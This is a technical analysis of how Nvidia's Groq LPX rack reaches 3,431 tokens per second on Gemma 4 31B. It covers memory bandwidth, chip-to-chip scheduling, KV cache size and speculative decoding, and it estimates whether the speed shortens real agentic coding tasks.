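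Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, says the CS-4 runs Llama 3.3 70B at 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second. Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model with more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, so if that figure is right, the CS-4 might well compete with LPX on Gemma, at least on short inputs. It could be far slower on a 100,000-token input, as the CS-3 apparently was.

Before it unveiled the CS-4, Cerebras had already announced that it was retiring Llama 3.3 70B from its service, so Hart's figures may describe the older machine. The 3,431 tokens per second comes from Nvidia's own private system, though Hart presents it as the speed of Groq's cloud. Groq had only announced plans to adopt the rack.

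The public rankings don't yet show how LPX compares with the CS-4. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, a Chinese version of the provider list that uses the definition of output speed introduced on 3 November, covers ten services. None is from Cerebras, Nebius or Groq, so the list includes neither LPX nor the CS-4.

It is therefore unknown whether the CS-4, or any other machine, has run Gemma 4 31B faster than LPX on a 100,000-token input. Cerebras may not care much about beating LPX on this test. It recommended Qwen 3.8 27B, a stronger model of similar size, to the customers who lost access to Gemma on its shared service. Hart also reports that the company provides an ultrafast service for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most programmers would value a fast version of a leading model more than a speed record on Gemma.

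## How does LPX generate tokens so quickly for one user?

LPX keeps all of Gemma 4 31B in very fast memory spread over many chips, so reading the model takes almost no time. Exchanging partial results between chips is probably what limits the speed, and Nvidia designed the chips and their compiler to make these exchanges shorter. The tested system very likely also used speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens from one pass through the model.

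### Reading the weights

Most of a model's parameters are weights, which are numbers the model multiplies its intermediate results by. The Cryptonomist (2026) points out that the weights are the same for every prompt, and only the intermediate results change from token to token. Gemma is dense, so the chips have to read all of its weights in every pass.

With one user and one token per pass, each weight that a chip reads takes part in a single multiplication and a single addition. The chip can do that arithmetic much faster than its memory can deliver the weights. Without speculative decoding, the speed limit is therefore roughly:

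maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Nvidia's Rubin GPU keeps weights in HBM, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and reads them at 22 terabytes per second (TB/s). Gemma's weights take up 61 GB at 16 bits each, according to Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, so about 31 GB at 8 bits. Reading 31 GB at that speed takes 1.4 milliseconds, so a single Rubin GPU could generate at most about 720 tokens per second for one user, or half that at 16 bits.

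An LP30 chip uses SRAM on its own silicon and has no HBM. Nvidia's product page lists the SRAM bandwidth as 150 TB/s, almost seven times the HBM bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. A full rack has 256 of these chips, which can all read at once, so the combined bandwidth is about 40,000 TB/s. At that rate, reading Gemma's 8-bit weights takes less than a millionth of a second.

Bandwidth can't be the whole explanation, though. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack have a combined bandwidth of about 1,600 TB/s. They could read Gemma's 8-bit weights in 19 microseconds, which would allow more than 50,000 tokens per second for one user. The GPU services in the public rankings are far slower than that, so something other than memory bandwidth must be limiting large groups of GPUs.

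### 291 microseconds per token

At 3,431 tokens per second, LPX has 291 microseconds for each token. The table compares this with the time individual steps take, assuming for now that each pass through the model yields one token.

| Step | Time in microseconds | Share of the 291 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip reads its entire 500 MB of SRAM | 3.3 | 1.1% |
| One of Gemma's 60 layers, if all take equally long | 4.9 | 1.7% |
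| Data travels from one chip to another | 0.35 | 0.12% |
| 256 chips read one layer's 8-bit weights | 0.013 | 0.005% |

Since the chips read in parallel, the whole rack can also read everything it stores in 3.3 microseconds. Each token needs about 61 billion operations on the weights, and the rack can perform 315 million billion 8-bit operations per second, so in theory the arithmetic takes 0.2 microseconds. Real chips don't reach these peak rates on such small calculations, but even at a tenth of them, reading and arithmetic together would take only a few percent of the budget.

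The layers have to run one after another because each needs the previous layer's output. That leaves 4.9 microseconds per layer. Tom's Hardware gives the chip-to-chip latency as 0.35 microseconds, so about 14 transfers in a row would use up a layer's time. Reading the layer's weights takes less than a twentieth as long as a single transfer.

### Splitting each calculation across many chips

Nvidia's technical post attributes the speed largely to tensor parallelism, in which many chips share each calculation. Inside Gemma, a list of 5,376 numbers represents the current token, and each layer multiplies that list by large tables of weights. Each chip stores a slice of every table and computes part of the result. The chips then have to combine their parts, because the next calculation usually needs the full result.

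The usual way of splitting a layer requires two rounds of combining, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part, which processes the token on its own. Gemma's 60 layers would therefore need 120 rounds per pass.

Each round takes at least two transfers in sequence. Chips send their partial sums to the chips that add them up, and those chips send back the totals. An LP30 has 96 links, so it can't connect directly to all 255 other chips in a full rack, and some data may need two hops per transfer. Each layer therefore needs four to eight hops, which take 1.4 to 2.8 of the available 4.9 microseconds. This is a rough estimate because Nvidia hasn't published how it divides Gemma among the chips, but it suggests that communication takes far more time than memory access.

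The same calculation shows why adding GPUs doesn't help one user for long. Splitting the work among more chips shortens the reading but leaves the cost of coordination:

time per pass = (time for one chip to read all the weights ÷ number of chips) + time spent combining results

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of combining takes 5 microseconds on GPUs. The 120 rounds in a pass would then take 600 microseconds. Eight Rubin GPUs would need another 174 microseconds to read Gemma's 8-bit weights, for a total of 774. With 72 GPUs, reading would take only 19 microseconds, but the total would still be 619, so nine times as many GPUs would give a speedup of 25%.

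Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), a Portuguese article based on reporting by The Register, speculates that LPX instead mainly uses pipeline parallelism. In this arrangement, different chips hold different parts of the model, and a token passes from one chip to the next.

A pipeline needs much less coordination, but most of its chips are idle at any moment when it serves a single user. If only one chip worked at a time, the chips' reading times would add up to 205 microseconds for Gemma's 8-bit weights and 409 for its 16-bit weights. The 8-bit version would just about fit into the 291 microseconds, so the measured speed alone doesn't rule out a pipeline. However, Nvidia credits "high tensor parallelism" in its post. It may well combine the two methods by giving each layer to a group of chips that share its calculations.

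### Planning every transfer in advance

Peddie, in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives a simple formula for the time a transfer takes:

transfer time = A + N ÷ B

A is the fixed delay before the data starts to arrive, which Nvidia calls "first bit latency". N is the amount of data, and B is the bandwidth of the connection.

For one user, N is only about 10.8 kilobytes, the size of a token's 5,376 numbers at 16 bits each. An LP30's 96 links can together send roughly 1.3 TB per second, so N ÷ B is about 8 nanoseconds. If the reported 350 nanoseconds is the fixed delay, the whole transfer takes about 358 nanoseconds, and doubling the bandwidth would save only about 4 nanoseconds.

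A batch of 1,000 users would have a thousand times as much data to send, which would take about 8 microseconds. The fixed delay would then hardly matter. Hardware built mainly for large batches can therefore tolerate delays that would greatly slow generation for one user.

In an ordinary network, much of the fixed delay comes from decisions made while the program is running. One chip may have to request data and another confirm that it is ready. The network also has to choose a link for each transfer and decide which goes first when two need the same link. Suppose that the request and the confirmation each took 350 nanoseconds, as long as the transfer itself. Four transfers per layer would then take 4.2 microseconds, almost all of the time available.

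LPX avoids these negotiations because its compiler plans every clock cycle before the run. The compiler can do this because it has a full description of all the computing units, memory blocks and links in the rack. A chip sends data in the same cycle it becomes ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives, without the two having to coordinate during the run.

This only works if every operation takes a predictable time. Most processors have features that make them faster on average but less predictable. Caches, for example, store recently used data nearby, so a read is fast if the data is in the cache and slow otherwise. The LP30 has no caches, no branch prediction (guessing which instructions a program will need next) and no out-of-order execution (rearranging instructions during the run). According to ServeTheHome, its network also has no hardware flow control, so a chip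 can't make a sender wait. A mistake in the schedule could therefore cause data to be lost or overwritten.

Gemma suits such a machine well because it is a dense model. Every token passes through the same weights in the same order, whatever the text is about, so the compiler can plan the computation in advance. A mixture-of-experts model selects some of its weights during the run, which makes planning harder.

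Each LP30 works as a processor and a router at the same time. Each link connects exactly two chips, so data for a chip further away travels through the chips in between. This avoids the delays that separate network switches would add. The compiler plans the routes together with the calculations and can make sure that two pieces of data never need the same link in the same cycle.

#### Sending results before the calculation ends

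The compiler can also overlap calculation with communication. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is its own sum of products, called a dot product, and doesn't depend on the others. A chip can therefore send the first numbers while it is still calculating the rest.

LPX sends results between chips in vectors of 320 bytes. As soon as a chip has computed 320 columns of a result, it can send them over a link. The largest intermediate result in Gemma's feed-forward layers has 21,504 numbers, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. At one byte per number, that is about 67 vectors, which many chips can compute and send at the same time.

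Suppose one chip has to produce ten vectors, each of which takes 20 nanoseconds to compute, 20 to put on the link and 350 to travel across it. If the chip computes all ten before sending any, the last vector arrives after 750 nanoseconds (200 + 200 + 350). If it sends each vector as soon as it is ready, the last one arrives after 570 (200 + 20 + 350). These timings are invented, but they show that overlapping computing and sending can save a useful amount of time without shortening the journey.

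#### The design dates from 2020

Groq described the basic design in *Think Fast*, a 2020 paper at the computer architecture conference ISCA. The chip was then called a Tensor Streaming Processor. According to Tom's Hardware, the LP30 descends directly from that chip, and Nvidia reused the paper's title for its Hot Chips talk.

The paper came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so Groq can't have developed the design for the agents that Nvidia now promotes it for. But the design turned out to suit language models, which repeat a fixed series of calculations for every token. Each calculation involves very little work for a single user.

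Nvidia's account of the speed is convincing as engineering, but most of the evidence comes from Nvidia. The company hasn't published a comparable first-bit latency for its GPUs, and no one can run an LP30 with the scheduling switched off to see how much slower it gets, so it is hard to say how much of the speed comes from the compiler and how much from the SRAM. The two also depend on each other, because without fast exchanges between chips, the chips would spend most of their time waiting, however quickly they could read their memory.

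### Why did a longer input hardly change the speed?

LPX was about as fast with 100,000 input tokens as with 10,000, even though the KV cache grows with the input. Nvidia attributes this to deterministic hardware combined with tensor parallelism. Gemma's design is also part of the reason.

Only 10 of Gemma's 60 layers are global, meaning they use the full context. The other 50 are local and use just the latest 1,024 tokens. A local layer does the same amount of work with 100,000 input tokens as with 10,000, because both inputs are longer than its window.

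The size of the cache follows from the model's published dimensions. In *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that Gemma needs, each global layer has 4 key-value heads (sets of keys and values) with 512 numbers per key or value. With a key and a value for each head and 2 bytes per number, a token takes up:

4 × 512 × 2 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per global layer

A local layer has 16 heads with 256 numbers each, so a token takes up 16,384 bytes there, but the layer only needs to keep 1,024 tokens.

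| | 10,000 input tokens | 100,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cache for the 10 global layers | 0.8 GB | 8.2 GB |
| Cache for the 50 local layers | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Whole cache | 1.7 GB | 9.0 GB |
| Time for one Rubin GPU to read it | 75 microseconds | 410 microseconds |
| Time for a full LPX rack to read it | 0.04 microseconds | 0.23 microseconds |

An input ten times as long makes the cache only 5.4 times as large, because not all of Gemma's 60 layers cover the full context. If they all did, the cache for the long input would be about 90 GB. That might just fit into the rack's 128 GB of SRAM alongside 8-bit weights, but not alongside 16-bit weights.

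The cache could be smaller still, because Gemma's global layers reuse their keys as values, so a program doesn't need to store both in full. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) puts the saving at up to 37.5% of the global cache. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* shows how to achieve this by storing 640 numbers per head and token instead of the usual 1,024. It also reports a search of 15 software repositories in October and November 2026, which found no existing code that did this. Nvidia hasn't said whether LPX does. If it does, the 100,000-token cache would take up about 6 GB.

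For reading time, however, LPX's bandwidth matters more than Gemma's design. The longer input adds about 0.2 microseconds of reading per pass, less than a thousandth of the 291 microseconds. Even a 90 GB cache would take only about 2.3 microseconds to read if it fitted. On a single Rubin GPU with 8-bit weights, the same increase in input length would lower the maximum speed from about 680 to 550 tokens per second.

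These times assume that all 256 chips share the cache evenly. If the chips worked one at a time, as in the simplest pipeline, the longer input would add 49 microseconds per pass. A pass that took 291 microseconds on the short input would take 340 on the long one, so the speed would drop by about 14%. Artificial Analysis measured no drop, which is good evidence that many chips share the cache, as Nvidia describes.

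Cerebras's result is another reason to think the machine matters. Its service ran the same model but apparently lost more than half its speed on the long input, and heavier traffic probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

Determinism explains the speed less directly than Nvidia's wording suggests. Determinism makes it practical to divide the cache among many chips, which requires them to combine their partial results very quickly. A deterministic machine takes a predictable time for a given task, but a larger task can still take longer.

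The compiler has to fix its schedule in advance, even though the KV cache grows with every token. It could plan for some maximum context and always reserve enough time for that length. A 10,000-token request would then take as long per token as a 100,000-token one. Nvidia hasn't explained how it handles the growing cache, so this is only a possibility.

Nvidia forecasts that the speed will hold for several hundred thousand tokens, which is plausible for Gemma up to the model's limit of about 262,000. At that length, the cache would take up 22 GB, which the rack could read in well under a microsecond. A model in which every layer covers the full context would be a much harder test of the hardware.

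### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding often uses a small model, called a drafter, to propose tokens quickly. The main model can check all the proposed tokens in one pass because they are already available, like the input tokens in prefill.

Suppose Gemma is fixing the sign-up form and has written "if not email" in a line that should detect an empty address. The drafter proposes the next four tokens: ".strip", "()", ":" and "raise". Gemma checks them, and the first three match its own predictions, but it predicts "return" instead of "raise". The machine keeps the three matching tokens and adds "return", so a single pass produces four tokens. If the first token hadn't matched, the pass would have produced only one.

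Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the quality of the answer, because the main model makes the final choice of every token. A poor drafter slows generation but doesn't make the text worse. vLLM (2026), an open-source software project for running language models, describes the method as preserving the main model's output behavior. Speculative decoding would therefore be compatible with Nvidia's statement that the test involved no loss of quality.

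On a GPU, the main benefit of checking several tokens at once is that the chips read the weights only once for all of them. LPX reads its weights so quickly that this hardly matters, but it can save communication time in the same way. If the chips exchange data for five tokens at once, sending the data takes 40 nanoseconds instead of 8, and the total transfer time rises only from 358 to 390 nanoseconds. Checking five tokens should therefore take only slightly longer than generating one.

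Google supplies a drafter for Gemma. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a small four-layer network trained to work with the main model. It takes the main model's latest internal results as input and generates proposals one after another. It also reads the main model's KV cache, so it doesn't need its own prefill. Sharing the cache would be useful on LPX, where memory is scarce.

### Did the tested system use it?

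Nvidia hasn't said whether it used speculative decoding in the Artificial Analysis test. Its technical post mentions the method only as one way to use LPX together with a GPU rack.

The best evidence for speculative decoding is that the speed depends on the text. Without it, a machine with a fixed schedule should generate easy code no faster than difficult reasoning, because a dense model does the same work for both. Yet Nvidia's median on a set of coding questions was 4,767 tokens per second, 39% higher than the Artificial Analysis result. A fifth of those questions ran at 5,520 or more, at least 16% above the median. Code is often predictable, so a drafter tends to guess more of it correctly.

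The variation could have other causes. Artificial Analysis counted OpenAI tokens, while Nvidia may have counted Gemma's own, which could explain part of the 39%. Nvidia may also have configured the machine differently for the coding questions. Shorter inputs are an unlikely cause, because input length made almost no difference in the Artificial Analysis test. None of these would easily explain why some coding questions ran so much faster than others, although measurement delays could add some spread.

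Nvidia also had little reason to leave out speculative decoding, since Google provides the drafter, the output stays the same, and Nvidia was trying to set a speed record. The tested system very probably used it, because it is by far the best explanation for the figures. The evidence is stronger for Nvidia's own coding test than for the Artificial Analysis test, since Nvidia hasn't confirmed that the two used the same settings.

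### The time budget with speculative decoding

If a pass yields several tokens, the machine has more time for each pass. The number of tokens per pass on LPX is unknown, so the table shows a range. The table doesn't include the drafter's running time.

| Average tokens per pass | Time per pass in microseconds | Time per layer in microseconds | Transfers that would fit into each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
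| 1 (no speculative decoding) | 291 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 583 | 9.7 | 28 |
| 3 | 874 | 14.6 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,166 | 19.4 | 56 |

With three tokens per pass, LPX would have 14.6 microseconds per layer, and the estimated four to eight hops would take 10% to 20% of that. The chips would be much further from the limit set by their 350-nanosecond latency than the original budget suggests. The rest of the time would go to drafting, calculations that run below peak speed, and delays that Nvidia hasn't described.

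Drafting takes time, because the drafter also has to generate its proposals in sequence. Four proposals would add 16 passes through small layers to the main model's 60. If a drafter layer took as long as a main one, which is possible when communication is the bottleneck, each layer would have 11.5 microseconds to run.

The same assumption of three tokens per pass would also explain Nvidia's other figures. If every pass took 874 microseconds, the median speed on the coding questions would correspond to 4.2 tokens per pass. The 10,996 tokens per second that Nvidia showed on stage would correspond to 9.6, if they were all for one user. Without speculative decoding, that speed for one user would leave 1.5 microseconds per layer, enough for four transfers and almost nothing else. The stage figure therefore either involved speculative decoding or combined the output for several users.

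Speculative decoding also complicates the comparison with Cerebras. At three tokens per pass, LPX would complete about 1,140 passes per second, and the drafter would supply the rest of its speed. Cerebras can use a drafter too, and may have done so in August. If it didn't, part of LPX's lead came from software that Cerebras could add to its machines. Nvidia and Cerebras could resolve this by publishing their average number of tokens per pass along with their speeds.

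## Does the result measure agentic coding?

Artificial Analysis measured how fast LPX generates text when the model is given a long input. That is an important part of agentic coding, but no agent did a programming task in the test. The available data suggest that LPX would finish typical coding work about 1.4 to 4 times as fast as an ordinary service, and only slightly faster than its nearest rival. The claim of "minutes versus hours" is realistic mainly for tasks that consist of long reasoning with little waiting.

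Nvidia says in its press release that LPX "showcased world-class speed for agentic coding and other latency-sensitive workloads" in Artificial Analysis benchmarking. It cites no timed task for its separate claim about "minutes versus hours".

### One request at a time, without tools

Each request in the August test stood alone. The model didn't read files, run code or get a second turn.

In an earlier post about the first AA-AgentPerf results, Nvidia wrote that existing benchmarks, which measure one model call, "weren't designed for agentic workloads". That criticism also applies to the benchmark Nvidia cited for LPX.

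A test that sends a single request can't measure how well a machine reuses context from one turn to the next. A good service keeps the KV cache while the agent runs a tool, then processes only the new part of the context. If the service has discarded the cache to make room for other users, it has to process the whole context again while the agent waits.

The length of the input was realistic, though. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. In the median model call, the service reused 119,000 tokens of earlier context, processed 875 new ones and generated 214.

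The outputs are short because the agent often writes only its next command. This limits how much faster decoding can help, since a 214-token reply takes 3.6 seconds even at 60 tokens per second.

### Nvidia's own coding test

LPX reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second on coding questions from SPEED-Bench, a public benchmark. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) created it to compare methods of speculative decoding. They all work for Nvidia, so the company supplied the benchmark, the machine and the measurement.

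One part of SPEED-Bench has 880 prompts, 80 in each of 11 categories. Many of the coding prompts come from programming contests and ask for code in languages such as Python, Go and JavaScript. They average 218 tokens. Another part has inputs of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, but it groups code with other predictable tasks, such as sorting passages of text.

Nvidia doesn't specify which part it used. Its description, "coding questions", fits the 80 short prompts much better. If it used those, the inputs were several hundred times shorter than the 100,000-token inputs in the main test.

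A question of this kind resembles an exam exercise, in that the model receives a problem and writes a solution, with no existing project to explore and no tests to run. The benchmark also measures only speed and the number of tokens each pass through the model produces, not whether the code works.

Speculative decoding benefits from predictable code. In the benchmark's GPU tests, Llama 3.3 70B with one common type of drafter produced 3.00 tokens per pass on coding, 23% more than its average of 2.44 across all categories. A similar effect on LPX could explain much of the gap between Nvidia's coding result and the Artificial Analysis speed.

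The coding result is still relevant to agents, because much of their output is code and commands. LPX might therefore exceed 3,431 tokens per second in real agentic use, but Nvidia's test doesn't show that it would, because the test probably combined predictable text with very short inputs.

### Benchmarks that imitate coding agents

Three benchmarks are much closer to how coding agents use a model, but LPX doesn't appear to have a published result on any of them.

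#### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis launched the AA-AgentPerf benchmark on 12 June 2026 (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The company recorded AI agents resolving issues in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns. The benchmark replays these sessions on a machine, simulating many agents working at once.

The benchmark pauses for a realistic time instead of running the agents' tools. The pauses range from less than 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about 1 second, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Inputs average about 27,000 tokens. The median output is only about 150 tokens per turn, according to the company's *AA-AgentPerf* page.

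At launch, the main result was the number of agents a machine could serve per megawatt while meeting set minimum speeds. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model from China, the minimums were 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. At least three quarters of requests had to reach the required speed. The wait for the first token also had a limit, which ranged from 10 seconds at the lowest speed to 3 seconds at the highest.

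LPX would easily exceed all three speeds if it matched its Gemma result on such a model. A more interesting test would be the top level that Artificial Analysis announced for gpt-oss-120B, which requires 2,000 tokens per second and a first-token wait of no more than 1 second. Few machines could plausibly reach that level even for one agent.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the count of agents with a curve that shows a machine's total throughput at different speeds per agent. A curve for LPX would show how many agents can share the rack before each one slows down. The first results covered only Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but the benchmark is open to machines that store models entirely in SRAM. Gemma 4 31B isn't among the models listed in the current methodology, so a new LPX result might not be comparable with the August test.

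#### The multi-turn workload

The workload that Artificial Analysis added to its speed test in November covers hosted services. It draws tasks at random from the company's coding, knowledge work and automation evaluations, and the model works through each over several turns.

Artificial Analysis divides all the output tokens in a session by the time the service took to answer, not counting the time the tools took. Artificial Analysis could include LPX in this test as soon as a company sells access to it.

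#### AgentX and the "30x" claim

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis released the AgentX benchmark on 24 August, the same day Nvidia announced full production of LPX. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how the benchmark replays 393 Claude Code sessions from the firm's own work. The replay keeps the original pattern of requests, including bursts when an agent starts several helper agents. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the median output was 413.

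The first release covered Nvidia and AMD GPU systems. Nvidia then used AgentX in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* to claim up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on agentic work. This claim is easy to confuse with the LPX result.

The 30x figure compares two GPU racks, Vera Rubin NVL72 and the older GB300 NVL72, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia measured it and published it before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it. Nvidia mentions LPX in its post only as another part of the Vera Rubin platform. The figure is therefore not evidence about LPX, even though Nvidia promotes both it and the LPX result as advances in agentic AI.

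#### Testing whole tasks

Even a good result on these benchmarks wouldn't prove the claim about minutes and hours, because the benchmarks test how well a machine serves the model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* specifies that such a benchmark "does not grade whether an agent fixed a bug".

Artificial Analysis has a more suitable method for measuring agentic coding. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes running coding agents on complete software tasks and reporting how many they solve and how long they take. Someone could test Nvidia's claim directly by running the same agent and model this way on LPX and on an ordinary service, then comparing the times for the tasks completed on both.

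### How long would a whole task take?

Without such a test, the time for a task has to come from a calculation. If the agent takes one turn after another, the total is:

task time = sum over all turns of (first-token wait + output tokens ÷ output speed + tool time)

Output speed here excludes the first-token wait, as it did in August, because the formula counts the wait separately.

Suppose an agent needs 50 turns to add email confirmation to a sign-up form. Each turn, it writes 500 tokens and spends 4 seconds waiting for the first token and running tools. That takes 200 seconds on any system, plus the time to write 25,000 tokens. The total is 207 seconds on LPX, 229 seconds at the runner-up's 870 tokens per second, and 617 seconds at an ordinary 60 tokens per second.

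LPX would therefore finish the task three times as fast as the ordinary service. It decodes almost four times as fast as the runner-up but would finish only 22 seconds (10%) sooner, because the task would take 200 seconds even if decoding were instant.

The table varies the example. All the inputs are invented, and the waits are the same on every system.

| 50 turns with | Tokens per turn | Wait and tools per turn | LPX (3,431 per second) | Runner-up (870) | Ordinary service (60) | Runner-up's time ÷ LPX's time |
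|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outputs | 500 | 4 s | 207 s | 229 s | 617 s | 1.1 |
| Slow tests | 500 | 30 s | 1,507 s | 1,529 s | 1,917 s | 1.0 |
| Quick tools | 500 | 0.5 s | 32 s | 54 s | 442 s | 1.7 |
| Long reasoning | 5,000 | 4 s | 273 s | 487 s | 4,367 s | 1.8 |
| Long reasoning and quick tools | 5,000 | 0.5 s | 98 s | 312 s | 4,192 s | 3.2 |

When the agent reasons at length and its tools run quickly, the task takes 70 minutes on the ordinary service and less than 2 minutes on LPX. "Minutes versus hours" makes sense for this kind of task. But if the agent has to run a slow test suite on every turn, LPX and the runner-up take about the same time.

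If each turn included 4 seconds of waiting, the model would have to write about 7,100 tokens per turn for LPX to finish in half the runner-up's time. With 1 second of waiting, about 1,800 tokens per turn would be enough.

The number of turns doesn't change these ratios. In its Hot Chips blog post, Nvidia argues that "even tiny delays" during decode multiply across an agent's work, but first-token waits and tool time also add up. With 500 turns instead of 50, the first example would take ten times as long on every system, and LPX would still be only 10% faster than the runner-up.

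#### The first-token wait

The research group Epoch AI measured the wait for the first token from several commercial models, using prompts that the services had to process almost entirely from scratch. For a 100,000-token prompt, its fitted curves give about 1.3 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra and 3.8 seconds for Claude Opus 5.

LPX takes 0.15 seconds to write 500 tokens. If an agent lost its cached context and waited 3.8 seconds on every turn, it would spend 190 seconds waiting and 7 seconds decoding over 50 turns. Gemma is probably a much smaller model than Claude Opus 5, so its waits could be shorter, and a service that keeps the cache would shorten them further. But an operator who buys LPX for coding agents will need fast prefill and reliable caching to benefit much from its decode speed.

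### How real coding agents spend their time

Studies differ on how much of real agents' time goes to the model. The table gives the share for four kinds of work, and how much faster each could be if model calls took no time.

| Study | Type of work | Share of time in model calls | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceLab | Developers' own daily work | 41% | 1.7 times |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding tasks, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 times |
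| Yuan and colleagues | Software engineering benchmark | At least 82% | At least 5.6 times |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis benchmark | 96–98% | 25–50 times |

#### Developers' daily work

TraceLab is the best guide to everyday use because it comes from people doing their own work. The agent took an average of 4.3 minutes to give its final answer after a developer's instruction, and tools accounted for 2.5 of those minutes. Speeding up the model alone could not have brought the average below 2.5 minutes, however fast the chip.

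The TraceLab data also provide realistic inputs for the formula. The average turn had about 520 output tokens and 16.8 seconds of tool time. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a first-token wait of 3.1 seconds and a median decode speed of 61 tokens per second. These figures give about 28 seconds per turn. The turn would take 20.1 seconds at LPX's decode speed and 20.5 seconds at the runner-up's. LPX would complete the turn about 1.4 times as fast as the ordinary service and 2% faster than the runner-up.

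Nvidia's example of 5,000 tokens per turn looks unusually long. Ninety percent of Claude Code's turns had fewer than 1,700 output tokens, and 99% of Codex's had about 3,500 or fewer. Turns of 5,000 tokens do occur, especially when a model reasons at length, but a calculation that assumes every turn is this long represents an exceptional task.

The averages hide a large difference between short and long jobs. The median instruction took 38 seconds. The median model time was 29 seconds and the median tool time 0.3 seconds, so a typical short request should feel much faster on LPX. But tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of the tool time, so a faster model probably helps least with jobs that take hours.

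The TraceLab figures may understate the benefit of faster decode. The study lists delegating work to another agent as a tool, but much of the time spent on delegated work presumably goes to generating text, which LPX would speed up. The participants also used the agents for research, so some of the slow commands may have been long experiments that most programmers wouldn't run.

*AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that coding agents use, finds a similar limit on how much a faster model can help, but for a different reason. Model calls took 40–45% of the time, while starting the agent and its isolated software environment took 31–48%. A developer who keeps one session open would wait for this startup only once. Excluding startup, tools took an average of 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another, which leaves much more room for a faster model to help. Running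 tests took most of the command time with one model and the largest share with the other.

#### Agents that use Gemma

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for Nvidia's side. It reports tests of Claude Code with Gemma 4 31B and with a similar-sized Qwen model on two H100 GPUs. Model calls took 71–98% of the running time across five benchmarks.

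On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, tools took at most 17.7% of the agent's time. When Gemma used reasoning, decode took 91% of the model time and prefill took the rest. Decode therefore took about three quarters of the agent's time or more, and eliminating it would make the agent about four times as fast or more. LPX is fast enough to come close to that speedup.

The H100 is an older GPU, and a dense model such as Gemma is slow on it, so the model takes up a larger share of the total time. The benchmark tasks probably also needed fewer long builds and experiments than the developers' daily work. These differences could explain most of the gap between this study and TraceLab.

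But a fourfold speedup is far from enough to cut hours to a few minutes. Faster decoding could reduce two hours to ten minutes only if decode took up more than 90% of the original time. The data analysis tasks might meet that condition, but the software engineering results don't show that coding usually does.

Yuan and colleagues also found that Gemma wasted many turns. On SWE-bench Pro, 37% of its attempts to edit a file failed in one reasoning setting and 78% in the other. On a data analytics benchmark with reasoning off, it got stuck repeating failed edits, and one task lasted 786 turns. Turning reasoning on reduced the average on that benchmark from 109 turns to 18. LPX would let developers leave reasoning on without a long wait.

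But a stronger model on slower hardware might still finish first. In the example with short outputs, suppose the stronger model needs 50 turns and Gemma needs 150 because of failed attempts. Gemma would take 622 seconds on LPX, slightly longer than the 617 seconds the stronger model would take at 60 tokens per second.

Agents could also use the speed to do more work instead of finishing earlier. Nvidia says faster generation gives them more time to inspect files, test code and check their results. In that example, the ordinary service writes 500 tokens in a 12-second turn. LPX could write more than 28,000 in the same time, so an agent could draft several solutions and pick the best. This could well be the more valuable use of LPX, but neither the Artificial Analysis test nor Nvidia's coding test measured whether it produces better software.

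### Other latency-sensitive uses

The Artificial Analysis prompts cover a variety of tasks, so the 3,431 figure applies to text generation in general as much as to coding. Nvidia mentions "other latency-sensitive workloads", but it doesn't appear to have published separate LPX results for any of them, such as a test of a voice assistant or a customer service system.

SPEED-Bench has ten categories besides coding, including summarization, multilingual tasks and roleplay, and Nvidia reported no LPX results for them. LPX would probably be slower on some of them. In the GPU test with Llama, roleplay yielded 2.04 tokens per pass, about a third less than coding. If LPX's speed fell by the same share from its coding result, it would still generate more than 3,000 tokens per second.

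A voice assistant would gain little from that speed, because people listen at only a few tokens per second. They notice the pause before the assistant starts to speak, which depends heavily on how long the first token takes to arrive.

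## How much hardware, power and money does the speed take?

Nvidia hasn't said how many chips generated the 3,431 tokens per second. If LPX held all of Gemma's weights and an uncompressed KV cache, it needed at least 80 LP30 chips, and Nvidia may have used all 256 in the rack. The company doesn't appear to have published the rack's price, its power consumption or the speed each user gets when several share it, so outsiders can only estimate the cost. However, a rack that serves one user at a time would almost certainly lose money at ordinary token prices.

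### How many chips ran the test?

Some press coverage, citing The Decoder and The Register, says that Nvidia used 64 LPUs, compared with one or two Cerebras machines. Nvidia does not say in its technical post how many LPUs it used for the test.

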